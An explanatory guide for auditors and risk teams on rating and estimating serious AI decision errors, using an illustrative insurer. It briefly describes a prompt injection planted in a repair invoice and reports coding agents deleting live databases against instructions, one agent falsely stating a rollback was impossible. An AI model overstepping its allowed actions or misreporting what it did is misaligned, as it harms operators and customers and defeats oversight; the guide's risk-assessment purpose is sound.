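# How internal audit and GRC teams should assess the risk of an AI system making seriously flawed decisions

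## What a serious AI decision error is and who in an organization checks for it

Companies and public bodies now let AI systems approve credit, release payments and accept or refuse insurance claims, sometimes without a person reviewing the result. Some of those decisions are wrong, and a few cause serious damage. The people who assess that risk often have no background in machine learning. Internal auditors test, on behalf of the board, whether an organization's safeguards work. Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) teams set the rules by which the organization rates and limits its risks. Together, they must determine how much harm a wrong decision can do and how often one occurs, decide whether people must check the system's decisions, and find out whether the checking works.

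Take an invented insurer whose AI system decides 50,000 household claims a year. That figure, like every other figure about this insurer, is illustrative.

### Which mistakes count

A serious decision error is a wrong AI decision whose harm exceeds a limit the organization set in advance. The organization needs to put in writing both that limit and the standard for judging whether a decision is wrong. For the insurer, the standard is the policy wording and the claims manual as an experienced adjuster would apply them to the same file. The organization needs to set the limit before anyone sees the errors, because managers who choose one afterwards will be tempted to put it just above the harm that occurred.

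Suppose the insurer sets its limit at a loss of $5,000 to the customer or the company. A family claims $18,000 for a burst pipe, but the system wrongly classes the damage as a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim. This is a serious decision error because the family's loss is over the limit. Pricing a stained carpet $40 too low is also an error, but not a serious one. If the system makes the same $40 error in 20,000 claims, however, customers lose $800,000, so the insurer also needs a limit on the total harm from a single cause.

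A security breach is different from a decision error. An intruder who copies the claims files has caused a breach even if every claims decision that day was right. One event can be both, as when a fraudster hides an instruction in a repair invoice that leads the system to approve the payment (prompt injection). The security team then has to fix the vulnerability, and the claims team has to find and reverse the wrong payments. An auditor who files the whole event under "cyber" will leave those payments out of the error count.

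The hardest case to distinguish from an error is a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Suppose the insurer pays for a roof repair based on a competent surveyor's report, and the roof fails in the next storm because of a defect nobody could have seen. The decision was still right. Reviewers can test a case like this by giving an experienced adjuster the original file, without the later events, and asking for a decision. If the file had contained a photograph of the defect and the system had ignored it, the decision would have been an error. Judging decisions by their outcomes can also hide errors, since a customer who accepts a wrongful refusal never appears in the complaint figures.

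### Risk, controls and what remains

In this report, risk is the possibility of serious decision errors, measured by how often they happen and how much harm they do. A control is anything the organization does to prevent such errors or to detect and correct them. The most important control here is the hybrid human-oversight control, in which an AI system makes or proposes decisions and people check some or all of them under set rules, with the power to change or stop them.

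Inherent risk is the risk before counting any control. Suppose that one claim in 100 would end in a serious decision error if nobody checked anything, which makes 500 a year. Now suppose that adjusters review every claim and that testing has shown a catch rate of 60%, meaning that they find and correct 60% of the serious errors put before them. What remains is the residual risk:

500 × (1 − 0.60) = 200 serious errors a year.

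Risk tolerance is the amount of a given harm that management and the board have agreed to accept, stated as a number where possible. If the insurer's tolerance is 100 serious errors a year and its residual risk is 200, it has to improve the system, strengthen the review or stop using the AI for some claims. The insurer can lower its estimate of residual risk to account for a control only as far as testing has shown that the control works. If nobody has tested how well the adjusters catch errors, the insurer has no basis for reporting a figure below 500, however experienced they are.

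Bank staff may know "inherent risk" in a different sense. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) bases a model's inherent risk on its complexity, assumptions and data quality, and treats the size and importance of the decisions separately as materiality. A simple model that decides on billions in loans could therefore have a low inherent risk rating in a bank's model inventory and a high one in its audit plan. The teams responsible for the inventory and the plan should agree on one meaning before they compare ratings.

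Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the error when people perform it as written. Its operation is effective if people performed it and it worked over the period tested. Suppose the insurer requires an adjuster to approve every refusal above $5,000. If the adjuster's screen shows the system's summary but leaves out the customer's photographs, the design is faulty even if adjusters review every refusal. If the screen shows everything but one adjuster approves 300 refusals in an afternoon, the design may be sound while the operation fails. Auditors usually assess design first, since sampling the records of a control that could never have worked wastes time.

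### Who does what

Management owns the decision and the controls over it, even when a vendor built the system or the data science team runs it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) calls for each generative AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for what it does. COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a body that five accounting and audit associations fund, and its 2013 framework is a standard reference for internal control. For the insurer, the owner would be the head of claims.

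GRC supplies the method for rating risks and challenges the ratings that management produces. This challenge can easily become a formality. The Federal Reserve says an "effective" challenge comes from people with the expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A junior risk analyst who can comment on the claims system but cannot delay its launch lacks that standing.

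Internal audit tests the whole arrangement, including GRC's part in it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and gives independent assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that governance, risk management and controls are effective. The paper is about companies that build the most advanced AI models, but the description fits an insurer or a ministry equally well.

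| Task | Management | GRC | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm limits and tolerance | Proposes them to the board | Checks that someone can measure them | Tests whether the organization keeps to them |
| Risk rating | Rates its own system | Sets the method and challenges the rating | Tests whether method and challenge work |
| Human review of AI decisions | Designs, staffs and runs it | Sets minimum requirements | Tests design and operation |
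| Errors that come to light | Corrects them and compensates customers | Looks for patterns across systems | Reports unresolved ones to the board |

Internal audit may not design a control that it will later audit, because it would then be assessing its own work. Auditors can still point out problems before launch, for example by telling the head of claims that the review screen lacks the photographs. But they should not write the rule that decides which claims go to an adjuster and then audit it a year later. The Federal Reserve draws a similar line for banks, where internal audit would generally not repeat the work of developing or validating a model but would evaluate whether the people doing that work are rigorous. In a small organization, one person may hold two of these roles, and the usual remedy is to have an outsider do the test.

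### Why AI decisions are harder to audit

Conventional claims software applies fixed rules and gives the same claim the same answer every time, so an auditor can learn a good deal about all the claims under a rule by testing one example. Generative AI, which produces text and other content from learned patterns, can give two different decisions when the same claim is submitted twice. COSO calls its outputs probabilistic. One correct result is weak evidence that the next will be correct, so the auditor needs a sample large enough to estimate the error rate. Older statistical scoring models mostly return the same answer for the same input, so it helps to ask early which kind of system is in use.

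The system may also have changed between the auditor's tests and the release of the report. Vendors update their models, sometimes without visible notice, and staff alter the prompts (the standing instructions that steer a generative system). COSO wants such changes to trigger a fresh risk assessment before they affect operations. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a model's behavior, of the technical and organizational systems around it, and of its governance, and they judge that findings about the model's behavior go out of date fastest. They didn't measure this, but it agrees with ordinary experience of software. At a minimum, the insurer should store the model version and the prompt version with every claims decision, because otherwise nobody can tell which decisions a test result covers.

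A bad model update can misread an exclusion in every water-damage claim in the country as soon as it goes live, whereas a human adjuster's misreading affects only that adjuster's caseload. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes many decisions wrong at once. The insurer handles about 960 claims a week, so if a fault goes unnoticed for three weeks, the system will have processed nearly 2,900 claims with it. An average error rate over the year hides such a failure. The Federal Reserve therefore wants banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, looking for shared data, assumptions or methods that could cause problems in several models at once.

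Finally, a generative system's wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. When a tired adjuster makes a bad decision, the file often shows signs of it, such as sparse documentation or a hesitant note. The AI system's incorrect refusal of the burst-pipe claim is written as fluently as its correct refusals. COSO, which describes generative AI as sometimes "confidently wrong", advises treating each output as a claim that needs evidence. This is sound advice, but following it 50,000 times a year takes a lot of work.

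### What the main guidance offers and leaves out

COSO's February 2026 publication gives an auditor of generative AI more to work with than other recent publications. It keeps the five components and 17 principles of the 2013 framework, sorts AI uses into eight capability types, and adds minimum control expectations and sample metrics. For financial reporting, it treats management as relying on AI when the AI's output forms part of the evidence that a control works. A manager who approves journal entries by looking only at the AI's matching is relying on it, unlike a control owner who redoes the match on a sample. When management relies on AI, COSO expects a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, a sample with a rationale, and retained evidence. The same distinction would be useful outside finance, for example when an adjuster approves refusals from the system's summary alone.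 The publication covers only generative AI, although many of its principles apply to other kinds, and it assumes that ordinary IT controls such as network security are in place. Its metrics are starting points, so the organization still has to set its own limit for serious errors.

In 2026, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, added support tools to its AI Auditing Framework. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) lists among them questionnaires for management, enterprise risk management, the audit committee and the board. Auditors can use these to find out quickly who thinks they are responsible for what. Because the answers come from the people under audit, an auditor still has to test them against actual decisions.

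ISACA, the professional association for IT audit and governance, issued the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework in February 2026, the first update since 2020. It sets standards for how IT auditors plan, perform and report their work, and now includes guidance on auditing AI and machine learning. A revised companion guideline covers choosing and evaluating audit samples, which matters a good deal when an AI system's outputs vary. Both documents govern the auditor's conduct and don't set limits on AI errors, such as how many wrong refusals an insurer may tolerate.

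On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had shaped model risk management at American banks since 2011. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human input) as too new and fast-changing, but other AI models remain in scope. If the insurer were a bank, the guidance would cover a statistical model that estimates repair costs but not the generative system that reads the customer's letter and drafts the refusal. The Federal Reserve leaves the controls for generative and agentic systems to each bank's risk management.

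OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July, and the regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a separate request, from the FDIC alone, about how it examines banks' IT.

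On November 4, 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap by issuing a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but auditors will probably read it anyway because it indicates what an examiner may ask. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that consequential or fast-changing uses may warrant more frequent or more substantive audit coverage. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that one-time validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose vendors modify them. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose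 as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

### How many audit functions assess AI

Few of the available figures measure who checks AI systems for serious errors. Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May 2026 and found that 93% reported some use of AI in their own departments, while 60% had no formal AI strategy. These results describe how auditors use AI rather than how they audit it, and because the poll was taken at a webinar, it may well have attracted executives who were more interested in the topic.

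The most direct figure on the auditing of AI comes from *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026), which reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The figure is secondhand and deserves little weight without the original survey's sample and wording. An "AI assessment" could be a thorough test of claims decisions or a brief review of the acceptable-use policy.

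A 2026 survey by The IIA and the audit software company AuditBoard offers firmer but narrower evidence, because it is about fraud that criminals commit with the help of AI. 51% of respondents said their audit function advises management on AI-related governance or policy, and fewer than 40% thought their function was adequately prepared to detect such fraud. The advisory role also affects independence, because a department that helps write the AI policy this year will need someone else to audit it next year.

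## Listing the decisions an AI system makes and rating the harm of a wrong one

An assessment should start from a list of decisions rather than a list of AI models, because one model can make several kinds of decision, and errors in each can do very different amounts of harm. The invented insurer, whose figures are all illustrative, has a generative model that refuses claims and also drafts the letters telling customers the outcome. A clumsy sentence in a letter does almost no harm, while a wrong refusal can cost a family $18,000, so a single inventory entry such as "claims model, moderate risk" describes neither risk accurately.

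Several models may also contribute to one decision. In an insurance claim, one model might extract the date of the damage from the customer's email, another might classify the damage by cause, and a third might compare the cause with the policy's exclusions. A team that rates each model separately can rate all three as moderate and never rate the harm of wrongly refusing the claim.

The EU AI Act also classifies systems by the purpose they serve, according to *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, a guide by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues from Spain's Institute of Internal Auditors. Its chart gives hiring as an example of high-risk use and predictive maintenance as an example of minimal risk, although a company could build both with much the same technique. The guide describes the Act as it stood around its approval in 2024, so auditors should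 take deadlines and duties from the current text.

The organization still needs a list of its models, since a vendor's update to one can affect every decision made with it. It works well to keep this list alongside a list of decisions and to record the models used for each decision.

### What to record for each decision

COSO recommends an inventory that lists each generative AI use case with its owner, capability type, objectives, data sources, model, deployment method, criticality rating, dependencies and change log. Its sample entry, for a tool that reads invoices, describes the stakes only as "Moderate". An assessor needs more detail to rate the harm of a wrong decision, and the table provides it for two decisions by the insurer's model.

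| What to record | Refusing a claim | Drafting the outcome letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether the policy covers the damage | How to explain the outcome |
| For whom | Household customers | The same customers |
| How often (illustrative) | 50,000 accept-or-refuse decisions a year | 50,000 letters a year |
| Proposes or acts | Acts: the refusal stands unless someone intervenes | Proposes: a clerk sends the letter |
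| What happens next | The file closes and the refusal enters the customer's history | The customer decides whether to appeal |
| Who could notice an error | The customer, if she knows her policy | The clerk, the customer or complaints staff |

Assessors can easily misjudge whether an AI system proposes or acts, because a screen with an "approve" button can make an automatic decision look like a suggestion. The assessor should ask what happens if nobody does anything. The AI acts if the refusal goes out at midnight unless an adjuster stops it, and it proposes if the claim waits until an adjuster decides.

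The refusal letter is worth listing, even though it may look minor. If it leaves out the deadline for an appeal, the customer may lose her chance to challenge a wrong refusal, and the insurer may not find out about the mistake.

How finely to divide the decisions is a matter of judgment. A reasonable rule is to list decisions separately when errors in them would harm different people or be discovered in different ways. Wrongly refusing an insurance claim harms the customer, who may complain, while wrongly accepting one costs the insurer money, and the customer has no reason to report it. These are two entries, even though the same model produces both answers in the same step. Refusing a claim for a carpet and refusing one for a curtain can share an entry.

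Internal audit can test whether the list is complete by working backwards from outcomes. The auditor pulls 50 recent refusal letters, stopped payments and canceled policies, traces each to whatever produced it, and looks for a matching entry on the list. This finds decisions that a questionnaire misses, because respondents describe what they believe the system does.

### Decisions that hide inside other tools

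Teams can use COSO's eight capability types as a checklist when looking for the decisions an AI system makes. COSO gives insurance claims as an example of automated transaction processing, so anyone looking for "AI that decides claims" will find that type first. The other seven types can also change what a customer receives.

| COSO's capability type | A decision the insurer might miss |
|---|---|
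| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the date of the damage from an email |
| Data transformation and integration | Converting a contractor's damage codes into the insurer's own |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Accepting, refusing or paying a claim (the obvious one) |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Choosing which claims an adjuster sees |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Estimating the repair cost that sets the payment |
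| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging a claim as possible fraud, which holds the payment |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Selecting the evidence and policy wording that an adjuster reads |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answering an adjuster who asks a chat assistant whether damage is covered |

The early steps are the easiest to overlook, because few people think of reading a date as a decision. Suppose a customer writes 03/05 for May 3 and the tool reads March 5. If the policy began in April, the damage appears to predate it, and the refusal follows automatically. COSO describes a similar failure in a tool that extracted discount terms from supplier contracts. The tool read unfamiliar phrasing in a new template as "no discount".

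An output needs a full entry if an error in it could change what a customer receives, what an employee is allowed to do or what is recorded in the accounts without anyone first redoing the work. For other outputs, a line in the model list is enough.

COSO also recommends periodic scans or surveys for "shadow AI", tools that staff use outside formal oversight. An adjuster who pastes a surveyor's report into a public chatbot and asks whether the damage is covered has brought AI into a claims decision, and a team won't find that use by reviewing vendor contracts. COSO's main text and its appendix use slightly different names for some of the types, so a team should settle on one set before it starts classifying.

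### Writing a failure scenario

Risk registers often contain entries that are too vague to rate for harm, such as "the AI may hallucinate" (produce false statements that look plausible). A usable failure scenario includes a cause, the wrong decision that follows, the harm, and the time until someone notices.

COSO suggests finding causes by asking "What if…" questions about each capability and keeping the answers as evidence for audit planning and walkthroughs. The insurer might ask what happens if the vendor changes the model, contractors adopt a new report form, or the library of policy wordings lacks this year's edition. Including an adjuster helps, because adjusters know which documents arrive late, upside down or in another language.

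To describe the harm, the insurer has to define serious errors more precisely. It now counts as serious any refusal of a valid claim, whatever the amount, and any underpayment of a valid claim by more than $5,000. A serious error costs $8,000 on average, counting the money the customer goes without and the expense of correcting the case. The insurer tracks overpayments separately so that it doesn't mix its own losses with its customers' losses. These figures and those in the three scenarios below are illustrative.

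**A classifier misreads a policy clause.** A classifier is a model that sorts each case into one of a set of categories, here "sudden" or "gradual" water damage. The policy excludes gradual damage. After an update, the classifier starts to treat every leak behind a wall as gradual, and the system refuses valid claims. Roughly one in five of the insurer's 960 or so weekly claims turns on this clause and would otherwise be valid, so about 200 customers a week receive a wrong refusal. Customers take a week or two to complain, and the complaints team reports monthly. By the time someone sees the pattern, about five weeks have passed:

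1,000 wrong refusals × $8,000 = $8 million.

**A language model leaves out evidence.** The model condenses a long claims file into one page for an adjuster. The summary omits a second surveyor's report that arrived as a late attachment. That report attributes a cracked wall to a storm, which the policy covers, but the adjuster sees only the first surveyor's opinion and refuses the claim. This happens about 60 times a year and costs customers $480,000 in total. The insurer learns of a case only if the customer appeals and mentions the second report, so it may never learn of most cases.

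**An agent closes the wrong claims.** An employee asks an agent with access to the claims and payment systems to remove duplicate claims. The agent treats claims from the same address as duplicates and closes 400 genuine claims from large apartment buildings in four minutes. It also cancels hotel payments for 30 families who cannot live at home. The hotels call the next morning. Reopening the claims and finding emergency rooms costs $20,000 if the insurer can restore the records.

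Each scenario leaves out any planned human review because the purpose is to rate inherent risk. In the second scenario, an adjuster makes the decision, but she works from the faulty summary, so she is part of how the error happens.

### A harm scale with written anchors

If a form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", the head of claims and the company's lawyer can choose the same word and mean different things. Written anchors (short descriptions of each level) let them discuss whether a specific description fits. COSO tells organizations to analyze likelihood and impact but doesn't define levels of impact. The scale below is an example for the invented insurer and doesn't come from any standard. A hospital or a tax office would need different anchors.

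| Level | Money lost | Harm to people | Legal breach | Reporting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $500 | Annoyance or an extra phone call | Breach of an internal rule only | Staff correct the figure before anyone uses it |
| 2 | $501 to $5,000 | Weeks of delay or worry, with no lasting effect | A shortfall that the insurer can cure by paying the balance | Managers use a wrong figure internally |
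| 3 | $5,001 to $50,000 | A household lacks an essential repair or a place to stay | Denial of something that the contract or the law guarantees | A wrong figure reaches the board or a regulator |
| 4 | $50,001 to $1 million | Injury, illness or loss of a home | A regulator's fine or order | Published accounts need a correction |
| 5 | Over $1 million | Death or permanent injury | Loss of the license to sell insurance | The insurer withdraws and reissues its accounts |

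An error's rating is the highest level it reaches in any column. Averaging the columns would understate an error that causes a death but is mild in three other columns. Refusing a valid $900 claim is level 2 for money but level 3 for legal breach, because the contract entitled the customer to payment. For decisions that go against a customer, the insurer treats errors as serious from level 3 up.

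The team should apply the scale twice, once to a single wrong decision and once to all the harm the same cause could do before someone stops it. One refusal under the misread clause is usually level 3, but a thousand of them, totaling $8 million, are level 5. If the form has room for only one score, the assessor may enter the 3.

Records of past losses are a weak check on these ratings. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarizes a report by the business insurer Allianz Commercial, which found that AI's part in a loss is often difficult to identify and that some losses end up under older headings such as cyber, product liability or crime. On current claims, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, yet it rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks. Allianz sells cover against such losses, so it benefits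 if recorded losses appear to understate the risk. Any company can easily check the point about classification by searching its loss database for the AI system's name.

Allianz separates direct AI losses, which are caused mainly by the system's wrong output, from losses in which AI plays another part, such as a fraud that AI made easier or an outage that lasted longer because the company had no fallback. Only direct losses fit the definition of a serious decision error, so a team that uses outside loss figures should check which kinds they include.

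### Four features that a severity score hides

Two errors can have the same severity level and need quite different handling. COSO tells organizations choosing controls to consider how fast harm can spread and how difficult an error may be to detect, as well as the effect of the error itself. The number of people affected and the possibility of undoing the harm deserve separate ratings too. The insurer's illustrative anchors are:

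| Feature | Low concern | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number affected by one cause | Up to 50 | 51 to 500 | Over 500 |
| Speed of spread | A few cases a month | Many cases over days or weeks | Many cases within an hour |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore everything within a week | Staff can restore the money but not the lost time | Nobody can restore it, or nobody has tried |
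| Difficulty of detection | Someone notices within days | A pattern appears within weeks | Nobody may notice without a deliberate search |

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can build up from individually modest errors. The government used the scheme between about July 2015 and November 2019 to recover social security benefits it believed it had overpaid. Robodebt was rule-based automation rather than AI, but harm builds up in the same way when a model repeats one mistake across many cases.

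The system used income averaging, which the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. For example, a hypothetical casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported none, so she appears to have been overpaid. If a person didn't supply enough information to explain the difference, the government declared a debt.

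The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The average debt was roughly A$4,070 per person, and the average amount recovered was roughly A$1,970 from each person who paid. If we ignore the difference in currency, the average debt would be only level 2 in the money column of the insurer's scale. An assessor who considered only the money involved in a typical case could have called the risk moderate.

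Filling in the other columns would have corrected that impression. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to the assertion of a Robodebt. Many people who received the demands had little money to spare, so an amount that looks small in a spreadsheet could be large for them. This is why the record states for whom the system decides.

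The government is still compensating robodebt victims. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in further compensation, which the court approved on June 23, 2026, in addition to about A$112 million from the first settlement. Another A$13.5 million is for legal costs and up to A$60 million is for administration. Reuters (2025) put the government's total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all the canceled debts, many of which the government had never collected. The refunds and the two settlements alone come to about A$1.34 billion.

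The speed at which wrong decisions spread determines whether a person can step in before the last one is made. The harm from Robodebt built up over more than four years. The insurer's misread clause leads to about 200 wrong refusals a week, so someone who spots it on the third day can prevent most of the loss. Nobody can step in while an agent closes 400 claims in four minutes, so any protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a cap on how many claims the agent may close at once.

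### Whether anyone can undo it

People often judge whether a decision can be reversed by what they assume about their backups. Two incidents with coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, show that people can be wrong both when they assume a backup will work and when they assume it won't.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing in the running system should change (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, counts that Tom's Hardware traces to the agent's own messages. The agent's output also said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The deletion was reversible and the agent's output wrongly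 described it as permanent, though the case has become a standard example of an irreversible AI action.

Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. These changes dealt with what the agent could reach and how easily people could undo its actions. Lemkin had already explicitly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and that had not been enough.

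A case from April 2026 caused more business disruption. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, said a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's system asked for no confirmation and kept those backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Staff began to rebuild records by hand.

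The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from Crane. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, a brief item in The Verge, cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account of events. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to the same item, but an outage of more than a day is still a serious loss for a company whose customers depend on its records.

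To rate reversibility, an assessor should find out when staff last restored the data from a backup, how long it took, and whether any single account can delete both the data and the backup. An agent's explanation of what it did, or of what is still possible, is not evidence on either point. The insurer rates the feature as high concern until somebody has tried a restore.

Restoring records undoes only part of the harm. The insurer could reopen all 1,000 refused claims and pay them with interest, but a family would still have spent five weeks in a damp house and paid a fee for a loan to fix the pipe.

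### Whether anyone would notice

People notice an error when they have an independent idea of the right answer. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI process estimated monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the expense. The team found the omission in its month-end analysis because accountants compare each month's figures with what they expected. Nobody has an expected answer for an individual household claim, so this kind of comparison won't catch a wrong refusal.

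Omissions are even harder to see. In another of COSO's examples, a marketing team used AI to summarize what its competitors were doing, and one of the data sources stopped updating. The system kept producing summaries, but they left out a major competitor's new product. An omission like this leaves nothing on the page for a reader to question, which is also why the lost surveyor's report is so hard to find.

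Noticing an error also doesn't help unless it leads someone to stop the system. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions while Robodebt was running, and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The Federal Court of Australia found that the lack of a legal basis was clear by 2017 at the latest, about two and a half years before the scheme ended. The entry for "who could notice an error" should therefore also record where that person's complaint goes and whether anyone who receives it can switch the system off.

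### Rating the insurer's three scenarios

The ratings below apply the illustrative anchors to the illustrative scenarios.

| | Misread clause | Missing evidence | Wrongly closed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of one wrong decision | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Harm from the whole cause | Level 5 ($8 million) | Level 4 ($480,000 a year) | Level 3 ($20,000) |
| Number affected | High (1,000) | Medium (60 a year) | Medium (400) |
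| Speed of spread | Medium | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Medium | Medium | High concern until someone tests a restore |
| Difficulty of detection | Medium | High | Low |

The three scenarios look the same when judged one decision at a time. The misread clause does much more total harm than the other two, so it should get attention first. But ranking by total harm would put the agent last, even though its $20,000 estimate depends on a restore that nobody has tried. If the restore fails, the insurer will have to rebuild 400 claims from emails and paper, and some families could wait weeks for money they need now.

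Some risk teams multiply such ratings into a single number. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, the missing evidence ranks last of the three scenarios, because its low rating for speed offsets the concern that the insurer may never find out about it. It is better to keep the ratings side by side and estimate separately how often each scenario is likely to happen. When the head of claims and GRC disagree about a level, the file should show both views and the fact that would settle it, such as the date of the last successful restore.

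## Estimating how often serious errors happen and rating the risk

The invented insurer has rated how much harm a wrong decision can do. It now needs to estimate how many serious errors its system makes in a year before anyone corrects them. The earlier figure of 500, which illustrated inherent risk, was an assumption, and the insurer has to replace it with an estimate based on evidence. The insurer's figures in this section are also illustrative.

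### Where an error rate can come from

The table ranks six possible sources by how closely each resembles the live process. No standard prescribes this order.

| Rank | Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blind re-decision of a random sample of live cases | How often the system differs from competent adjusters on the claims it really receives | Evidence that never reached the file, and faults outside the sampled months |
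| 2 | Back-testing against known outcomes | How often past decisions fit what happened later | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |
| 3 | Purpose-built test set | Performance on cases that someone chose | How common those cases are |
| 4 | Complaints and reversals | Errors that somebody contested | People who never appeal |
| 5 | Vendor accuracy claims | A score on the vendor's data | The organization's own documents, rules and customers |
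| 6 | Expert judgment | What experienced people expect | Whatever they have never seen |

The insurer draws a random sample of 600 claims from all those the system decided over the past year, about 50 a month, including claims it paid without any trouble. An adjuster re-decides each claim blind, using the file as it stood on the day of the decision and without seeing the system's answer. A colleague then compares the two decisions. Hiding the answer guards against automation bias, because an adjuster who has already seen "gradual damage, refuse" is more likely to agree. If staff changed some decisions before they reached the customer, the comparison should use the system's original answer, since the aim is to measure inherent risk.

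Reviewing 600 claims at 40 minutes each takes 400 hours, so managers may well propose something quicker. The review can also miss errors caused by incomplete files. If a customer's second email never reached the claims file, the adjuster and the system both decide without it and can both be wrong. For a few dozen of the claims, somebody should check the mailbox for emails missing from the file.

Back-testing works well for the insurer's repair estimates because the team can compare them with contractors' final invoices. It works badly for refused claims because no later event shows that a claim was valid unless the customer contests the refusal. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The team can instead compare the system's decisions with adjusters' past decisions, but those will include the adjusters' mistakes and reflect last year's policy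 wording.

A test set lets the insurer try situations that rarely appear in a random sample, such as a fire and a flood in the same week. But if the system gets 12 of 100 difficult claims wrong, the 12% error rate applies only to that set. Results also depend on which documents are tested. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a tool that extracted termination clauses from contracts did well on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes.

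Test sets also lose value once the people building the system can see them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, gave the agents some test cases and held others back. Their finished work scored 18 points higher on the cases they had seen. The gap was still 12 points after the researchers removed two tasks whose practice data deliberately came from another field. The insurer should therefore keep part of its test set away from the vendor and its own developers.

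Complaints are easy to collect, but their number can be far from the number of errors. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers the private health plans that many older Americans use. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed. These reversals amount to about 9% of all refusals, but 88.5% of refusals were never appealed. If all the unappealed refusals were correct, about 9% of refusals were wrong, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was about 81%. The appeal data cannot narrow that range, and even the 9% is uncertain because some reversals follow new documents that the insurer did not have when it first refused.

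People appeal even less often in the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reviewed on appeal. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) summarizes KFF's later analysis of 2025 prior authorization data, in which insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace plans. All these figures combine decisions made by people and by software, so they can't be used as an error rate for AI. A sudden rise in complaints about one clause is still worth investigating the same day.

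When a vendor claims an accuracy rate, the auditor should first ask what the vendor counted. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic claims files. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied 95% of the individual policy rules correctly, but it got every applicable rule right in only 37% of claims. It correctly decided whether to pay in 80% of claims, and got both the decision and the amount right in 70%. A vendor could call any of these figures "accuracy" and would presumably report the highest.

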